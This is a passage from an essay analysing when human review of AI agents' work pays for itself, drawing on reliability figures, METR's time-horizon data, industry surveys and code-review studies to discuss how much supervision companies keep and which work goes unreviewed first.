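Reviewers may also defer to the agent on questions of judgment. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts did a statistical analysis with Claude Code. When an analyst had to choose between options, the researchers randomly assigned the agent one to favour, and the analysts chose it 86% of the time. These choices had more than one reasonable answer, so the analysts weren't necessarily missing errors, but a reviewer who usually adopts the agent's preference provides little independent judgment.

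Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of AI systems wears down the skills people need to oversee them, which would lower r in the formula. Companies could then find that review no longer pays for itself and drop it, even if their agents had not improved.

### Losses that an average hides

The formula uses a single figure for the loss, but most failures are cheap and a few are ruinous. It is better to count them separately. If an agent takes a catastrophic action on a share d of its tasks, at a cost of D each time, skipping review pays when

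fL + dD < c

An agent might fail 2% of its tasks, losing $200 each time, and cause a $20 million loss once in a million tasks. The ordinary failures would cost an average of $4 per task and the catastrophes $20, for a total of $24, so paying $20 to review each task would be worthwhile if the review caught every loss. If tighter permissions made the catastrophes ten times rarer, the total would fall to $6, less than the price of a review. The employer could then stop reviewing, even though the agent's success rate would still be 98%.

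d is hard to measure, and confirming a low value takes an enormous number of trials. An employer may know the first term well but have to guess the second, which can be much larger.

The average loss is also misleading for a company that can't survive the worst case. A small firm would go bankrupt long before $20 million losses averaged out to $20 per task. It could buy insurance, but the insurer would charge more than the expected loss, which would raise the number of nines the firm needs.

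If an agent leaks patients' records, much of the harm falls on the patients. The company's own L is then too low, so the company will stop reviewing too early unless the law makes it pay for that harm. The law can also require review regardless of cost. Mitchell and colleagues point out that governance frameworks already tell people who use high-risk AI systems to keep meaningful control and make the final decisions.

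Review has benefits besides catching errors. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) explains that code review spreads knowledge through a team and helps new members learn the code. Without this benefit, a team may find later failures harder to repair, so skipping review can do more harm than the formula shows.

### What people say agents need

Rabanser and colleagues say high-stakes autonomous work requires three to five nines of reliability. If a review costs $20, that corresponds to losses of $20,000 to $2 million per failure, which is a reasonable range for high stakes. They don't apply this requirement to all work, and they contrast an agent that manages an industrial plant with a coding assistant that sometimes suggests a wrong variable name, which is merely annoying.

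They also set a stricter test than breaking even. They think reliability would stop being an issue at three to five nines, however unpredictable the remaining failures were. They doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach that level, though they add that time will tell. They base this doubt partly on the modest gains in their reliability index, but the index is a poor guide to how fast agents add nines.

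Aviation's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours amounts to nine nines per hour. If a crash costs $2 billion, the expected loss per flight hour is $2 at nine nines and $2,000 at six. The target covers only catastrophes, so the comparable figure for an office agent is its rate of catastrophic actions.

A third view is that an agent only has to match the person who would otherwise do the job. Suppose a person does a task for h and fails at rate f_h, and an agent does it for a. If neither has a reviewer, the agent is the better choice when

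f < f_h + (h − a)/L

Suppose processing an invoice costs $10 with a clerk, who gets 1% of invoices wrong, and $1 with an agent. If a wrong payment costs $200, the agent can get up to 5.5% of invoices wrong and still save money, so it needs only 1.3 nines. If a wrong payment costs $20,000, the $9 saved per invoice hardly matters, and the agent needs two nines, the same as the clerk.

By this standard, a cheaper agent only has to match human reliability, which assumes that its failures cost no more than the clerk's. A clerk who can't make sense of an invoice usually asks someone, which takes a few minutes, while an agent may pay it anyway. Copies of an agent can also repeat one mistake across thousands of customers before anybody notices.

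### How reliable are people?

People fail trivial tasks about once in 100 to 200 attempts (2 to 2.3 nines), according to research that METR used as a rough guide for one of its curves. Requiring five nines of every unsupervised worker would therefore exclude people, even from trivial work. Organisations that need five nines get them by adding second signatures, alarms and spare equipment, and by limiting what any one employee can do.

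People do much worse on harder tasks. METR recorded both the failures and the successes of the professionals it timed. A curve fitted to their attempts gives a human 50% time horizon of 98 minutes, and the same method gives 137 minutes for GPT-5. On tasks that take an hour, people succeed a little over half the time and GPT-5 about two-thirds of the time, so neither reaches half a nine.

People's success rate falls more slowly than GPT-5's as tasks get longer, so people overtake it on tasks of more than about four and a half hours. The task length at which the curves cross is another kind of time horizon, the longest task on which a model is at least as reliable as a person. It suits the third view better than a fixed 50% or 80% threshold, because it doesn't hold a model to a standard that people may not meet.

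The crossing point is extremely sensitive to the human data. Claude Opus 4.5's curve is almost parallel to the human one, and the two don't cross until 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. That number can't be taken literally, since both success rates are close to zero for such long tasks. METR also regards its human results as weak, because the participants didn't have strong enough incentives to finish. On the fitted curve, people succeed at 22% of 16-hour tasks. If better-motivated people would have succeeded at 50%, the curves would cross at 36 minutes.

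So we can't tell from METR's data whether agents have matched people, but the data do show that people set a lower standard on difficult work than they seem to. In an office, a person who gets stuck can take longer or get help, but METR doesn't reward either in its tests. Employers also supervise people on difficult work, so an agent that matches an employee may need the same supervision.

### How much supervision companies keep

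For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the developers of 86 agents in production or pilot use. Of these agents, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran for fewer than five. Developers named reliability as their biggest problem.

The teams had mostly made failures rarer and less harmful without improving the model. One agent investigated faults in computer systems and wrote reports for engineers, but could not change the systems. Another prepared requests for insurance approval by following a fixed series of steps. Of the 20 teams, 16 used such predefined workflows. The only team that let an agent explore freely kept it in a sandbox and tested its work rigorously.

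Keeping runs short also helps. If an agent gets 99% of its steps right and a person checks its work every ten steps, each ten-step run has about a 90% chance, or one nine, of containing no errors.

Witkin cites the ten-step figure in Arachne as a sign of how little trust agents have earned. That was a fair reading for 2025, when Pan and colleagues collected their data, but their sample leaned towards people in their professional networks, and they warn against treating the percentages as fixed estimates. The same data show companies deploying agents, some with more than a million daily users, long before those agents had several nines of reliability.

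Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy found that the typical stretch of work in Claude Code, its programming agent, lasted only about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months. New users let the agent run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with 750 sessions of experience. Experienced users had moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in, and they interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for beginners.

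The longest runs lengthened smoothly, without jumping when new models came out. Anthropic takes this as evidence that models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them, and also cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of nearly five hours at a 50% success rate. That comparison is weak, because few people would leave an agent alone with tasks it fails half the time unless failures mattered very little. Anthropic says the two measures are not directly comparable. The smooth growth is better evidence, since it suggests that users' trust and habits, as well as the models' ability, limited autonomy.

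By summer, supervision of single actions was disappearing. Anthropic reported in August that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off. Shortly afterward, it made the automated check the default on most plans. People still looked closely at larger decisions, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude proposed, compared with 3% of its requests to carry out an action. Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

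Large organisations have been more hesitant. Salivio (2026), in *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key*, reports on a survey of 1,100 technology workers by the programming site Stack Overflow. Use of agents at work had risen sharply over the year, but most organisations still limited the agents' autonomy.

One later survey suggests a move away from unsupervised work. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) describes VentureBeat's August poll of 140 people at companies. Of those whose companies used autonomous agents, 32% already let some low-risk agents or changes go live without human review. But the share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% in July to 42%.

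A swing that large in a month calls for caution, because the respondents chose to take part and the two polls reached different people. But the hesitation has a plausible reason. Among companies that test agents before release, 61% had seen an agent or other AI feature pass the tests and then fail in front of customers within the past year.

### Who reviews agents' code?

Public software projects offer a more direct record than surveys. A programmer or agent proposes a change in a pull request, and somebody decides whether to merge it into the shared code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that 61% of 33,596 pull requests by agents had no recorded review.

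That sounds like a lot of unsupervised work, but much of it reflects which projects use agents. In projects with pull requests from both, 29% of the agents' and 35% of the people's had no review. Many reviews came from other AI systems. Counting only reviews that involved a person, the figures are almost equal, at 30% for agents' pull requests and 31% for people's. (About a quarter of the human comments on agents' code were instructions to an AI tool, so some of this was steering more than checking.)

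Human review of agents' code seems to have increased since agents first arrived. Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of agents' merged pull requests without human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards 14% in early 2026, which is about the rate for code that people write. Amplifying, which tracks agents on the code-hosting site GitHub, found that 54.5% of such pull requests had no human reviewer in July and August 2026, but its sample was only 268.

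These studies count review in different ways. One difficulty is how to classify a developer who asks an agent for code and then approves it. If the agent is the author, the developer is an independent reviewer, but if the agent is a tool, the developer is approving their own work. Agarwal and colleagues found that this choice determines whether agents' code gets more or less independent review than people's code.

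The records all show that software teams merge some of their own members' code without review. Teams had therefore accepted some unsupervised work before agents came along, and the amount of checking already varied from one change to the next.

### Which work goes unreviewed first

Autonomy has grown fastest in programming, even though the best agents have about one nine of reliability at most on real tasks, and often less. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the actions agents take through Anthropic's public interface, and no other field accounts for more than a few percent.

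Yoon (2026), in *How much can you delegate to agents?*, gives a practical rule that helps explain this. It asks whether the agent's work is easy to check and whether a mistake is cheap to undo:

| | Cheap to undo | Expensive to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Agent runs by itself | Agent takes on delegated tasks |
| Hard to check | Person stays in the loop | Agent only assists |

Much programming falls in the top row. Automatic tests catch many failures before they do harm, which lowers f, and a programmer can restore an earlier version, which lowers L. If being able to undo a mistake cuts its cost from $20,000 to $200, the agent needs two fewer nines.

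Two agents with different failure rates can fall on opposite sides of the same threshold, so Yoon goes too far in saying that the answer has nothing to do with the model. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, asks the better question of how much autonomy a task deserves and what checks would justify it. The answer can change when a better model is released, the tests improve, or the agent moves from a copy of the data to the live data.

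Programming also shows that autonomy at one stage of a job can have a much smaller effect on the final output. Witkin cites a study of 100,000 developers in which coding agents raised coding activity by 180% but product releases by only 30%. Review may be one of the things holding releases back, since people still decide whether to ship the code that agents write without supervision.

Law, medicine and finance will probably be harder. Anthropic notes that checking an agent's work in these fields may take as much expertise as doing it. By the formula, the effort of review makes it less worthwhile, but the harm a failure could do makes it more so. The stakes also vary within a single job. Utah's pilots began with acne creams and repeat prescriptions, where most mistakes do less harm than in cancer treatment.

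An employer can divide up a job in the same way. Suppose a company pays 1,000 invoices. A mistake costs $200 on 990 of them and $200,000 on the other ten, a review costs $20 and catches everything, and the agent gets 1% wrong:

| Policy | Cost of reviews | Expected losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review every invoice | $20,000 | $0 | $20,000 |
| Review none | $0 | $21,980 | $21,980 |
| Review only the ten large ones | $200 | $1,980 | $2,180 |

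If the company had to choose one rule for every invoice, it would keep the reviewer, and the agent would look too unreliable for unsupervised work. If it handles the ten large invoices separately, it can leave the other 99% to an agent with two nines. The large ones would need an agent with four nines. Each added nine lets the agent work alone on tasks with ten times as much at stake, so at three nines it could also take on invoices where a mistake costs up to $20,000.
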